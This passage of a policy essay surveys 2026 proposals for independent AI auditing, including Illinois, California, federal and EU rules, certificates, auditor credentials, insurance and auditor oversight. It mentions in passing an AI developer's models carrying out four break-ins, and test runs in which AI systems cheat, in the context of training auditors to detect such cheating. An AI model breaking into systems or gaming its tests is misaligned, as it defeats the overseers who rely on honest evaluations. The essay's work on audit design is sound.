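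California's final law keeps the verifiers but drops most of what earlier versions of the bill contained. A June 2026 version included a commission that would write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law has only working groups to help identify standards. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under a still earlier version, courts hearing lawsuits over injuries or property damage would have presumed that certified developers took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

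Dropping the presumption removed the strongest reason for a company to volunteer. But keeping it would have given developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier, since a certificate could protect them in court, and people harmed by their products would have had to overcome that protection.

Illinois therefore requires audits but does not register auditors. California will register them, although as of July 2026 it had not required any AI audits. Its legislators had tried several times to do so. A draft of the state's 2025 law on frontier AI required annual audits, but the final version left them out.

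### Federal drafts and a White House accord

A federal proposal would combine the two approaches. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. As the California committee describes it, a federal center would license IVOs, set their qualifications and discipline them. Large developers would have to hire one twice a year. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls this a dramatic expansion of the Illinois requirement.

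The draft's audit requirements are also stronger. The auditor would assess both whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it, so following a vague framework would no longer be enough. Developers would have to give auditors access to employees and records. But according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), two of the main sections would expire after three years, which is little time to establish a licensed profession.

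| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Federal discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No | Yes, twice a year |
| Who may do the work? | Anyone with "demonstrated competence" | Any registered auditor | IVOs, for those who want one | Licensed IVOs |
| Who checks competence beforehand? | The developer | Nobody | The state | A federal center |
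| Key date | Audits from January 2028 | Registration from January 2029 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Not law |

Two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the Illinois bill. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier models should face technical testing and audits, as airplanes do, and that the government should block models that fail. The company's accompanying proposal suggested exploring licenses for evaluators and paying them from government or pooled funds.

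OpenAI later asked Congress for mandatory national rules that include independent assessment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's blueprint (2026) objects that the blueprint looks like a list of obligations but is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Before ordering a third-party audit, lawmakers would need to settle what it should measure and who could carry it out.

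The White House accord of September 29, 2026, has the same gap. Six AI companies signed it, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It is voluntary and calls for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

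Avani Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigor. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules. The criticism is still sound, because a company could satisfy the accord by hiring the firm that helped design its safeguards.

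### Europe's missing standards

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets developers of most "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assess their own compliance. Some biometric systems need approval from a notified body, the kind of government-designated certifier that audited PIP, unless the developer has applied the official technical standards. AI in products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices, goes through the notified bodies for those products.

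Those technical standards are late. In 2023, the European Commission asked Europe's standards organizations to finish them by April 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. These dates have been moved to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules were delayed because Europe's legislators had required companies to conform before anyone had written down in detail what conforming meant.

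General-purpose models come under separate rules, which began to apply in August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Under the code, developers of models that pose the most serious risks should use qualified, independent external evaluators. A developer can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search.

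The second exception is realistic because good evaluators are scarce. But a developer that offered them little access or money might attract no applicants and then cite the shortage. Regulators could catch this only by examining the terms offered, and The Next Web reports that the team enforcing the act has 36 people.

### Certificates for companies and products

Companies can already get certified. The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organization manages AI. It requires a company to assess risks, assign responsibilities, monitor its systems and correct problems. A certifier checks compliance, usually with a full audit every three years and shorter visits in between.

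Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified it to this standard. The certificate covered the company's management processes and set no limit on how often a model may do something harmful, so the four break-ins by its models don't make it false. A customer would have been wrong to read the certificate as an assessment of Claude.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in 2025. It sets requirements for certifiers, including the competence of their audit teams, so that accreditation bodies can judge them. AI management systems therefore have a written standard, certifiers and a way to check the certifiers, but no equivalent exists for AI models.

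Some certificates do cover products. UL Solutions assesses equipment with built-in AI against UL 3115, an "outline of investigation", the type of document it uses when no full standard covers a product. This approach suits a device with a defined job better than a general-purpose model.

Desai describes a joint offering for AI agents announced by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It pairs an accountant's examination of a company's data controls, known as SOC 2, with certification to AIUC's standard. The certification includes quarterly technical tests of the agents. These are more frequent than the annual audit in Illinois, but a developer can still update a model several times between tests.

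### Credentials for individual auditors

Professional associations have started to examine individuals too. In 2025, ISACA, an association of technology auditors, launched a credential called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognized audit qualification, and they answer 90 multiple-choice questions on AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit techniques. The privacy association IAPP offers a broader credential in AI governance, which requires no prior qualification. Training companies also offer lead auditor exams for ISO/IEC 42001.

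These examinations can show that someone knows the relevant laws, terms and procedures, but not that they could find a dangerous flaw in a frontier model. Engineers have to complete four years of supervised work as well as written exams, and nothing comparable exists for AI auditors.

A practical examination for AI auditors seems feasible. Examiners could give candidates the records of 100 AI test runs, including 20 in which experts had confirmed cheating, and count how many of these cases each candidate found and how many false alarms each raised. Different examiners would arrive at the same score, which early engineering boards could not guarantee. Like every licensing examination, the test would cover only known kinds of failure.

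### Insurance that depends on an audit

Fire insurers paid for the first electrical testing laboratory because they had to cover the losses from fires. AI insurers could have a similar motive, but many general insurers have begun by limiting their coverage of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI.

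Specialist insurers now cover some AI failures. The reinsurer Munich Re has covered failures of AI performance since 2018. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses an AI system before insuring it and can pay out if the system later performs worse. For example, a policy might cover the resulting losses if a customer service chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95 percent at assessment to 85 percent a few months later. AIUC combines insurance with its standard and audits.

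Like the early fire insurers, these companies pay claims if they accept a poor audit, so they have a reason to be careful. Claims for wrong refunds or leaked customer data are also likely to be common enough to build a loss record.

The incentive is much weaker for catastrophes, because policies have limits. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $50 million accident as in a $1 billion one, so it gains nothing from safeguards that only make the larger accident less severe. Insurance will probably do more to improve customer service chatbots than to prevent the harms the Illinois law is about.

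### A profession that hardly exists

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations opposed AB 1405 as premature. They wrote that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources for such complex work. The Chamber's Laura Bennett told a hearing, according to Citizen Portal, that a registry without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust".

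These groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits. The Chamber also opposed SB 813's standards commission unless the legislature changed it, arguing that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for every industry and that established standards organizations were better suited to the job. Those organizations take years to write standards, as Europe has found. The warning about the registry is still reasonable, because if a registered auditor approves a company shortly before a serious incident, people may also stop trusting the careful auditors on the list.

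Supporters reply that demand will create the profession. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, told the same hearing that business depends on audited financial statements and that registered AI auditors could earn similar confidence. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois's 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

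History partly supports the case for licensing. Engineering licenses came decades before accredited courses, and the software engineering examination failed for lack of demand. A legal requirement attracts people who want to do the work but doesn't make them competent.

New York City tried to create demand for AI audits with a 2021 law that requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias and to publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under the law, so the missing audits don't prove that the others broke it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. It also warns that a badly designed assessment system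 could protect AI companies more than the public.

The Illinois law is harder to avoid, because it applies to companies based on their computing power and revenue. It also requires fewer auditors than the objection suggests. METR's study of research at Anthropic took about half a person-year of work. If a full audit took ten times as much and the law covered ten companies, the audits would take 50 person-years annually. Fifty good auditors would therefore be enough, though AI companies would like to hire the same people and can pay them more.

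### Who should oversee the auditors

Evaluators have tried to set their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. It also says AI companies should not own evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings.

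The forum also has a longer independence standard, AEF-1, which Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, considers full of loopholes. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not clearly forbid control by one. California's law is stricter about recent jobs and job offers. Bak-Coleman also notes that evaluators need to be invited back, a problem that neither the California nor the Illinois law solves.

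The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to address that problem. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit, so companies would no longer choose who examined them. The Gujarat trial, which combined assigned auditors with central payment and repeat checks, is good evidence that such a package can make audits more honest.

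The plan has two features that could weaken it. Paying the fees would be voluntary, so a company that feared a strict auditor might stay out unless a law or its customers required an audit. Auditors would also still audit the same few companies repeatedly, though a company could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report.

A less ambitious option is a shared fund without a federal body. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests having an independent nonprofit run the fund and define who qualifies as an assessor. Applicants would need strong security of their own and a record of finding weaknesses in AI systems. The fund would make assessors less dependent on any one client's fees, but a developer could still refuse to give a particular assessor access.

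Accreditation and funding come before an audit, but someone also has to check afterward whether the auditor did the work properly. Brundage and colleagues envision a mix of for-profit and nonprofit auditors, and a board like the one that inspects accounting firms could check both kinds. It would need the power to reopen a sample of audits, repeat some of the tests, and suspend auditors who had missed or hidden serious problems.

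No such board exists for AI, but California's AB 1405 makes one more practical. It requires registered auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, so a future board could examine audits done before it existed.
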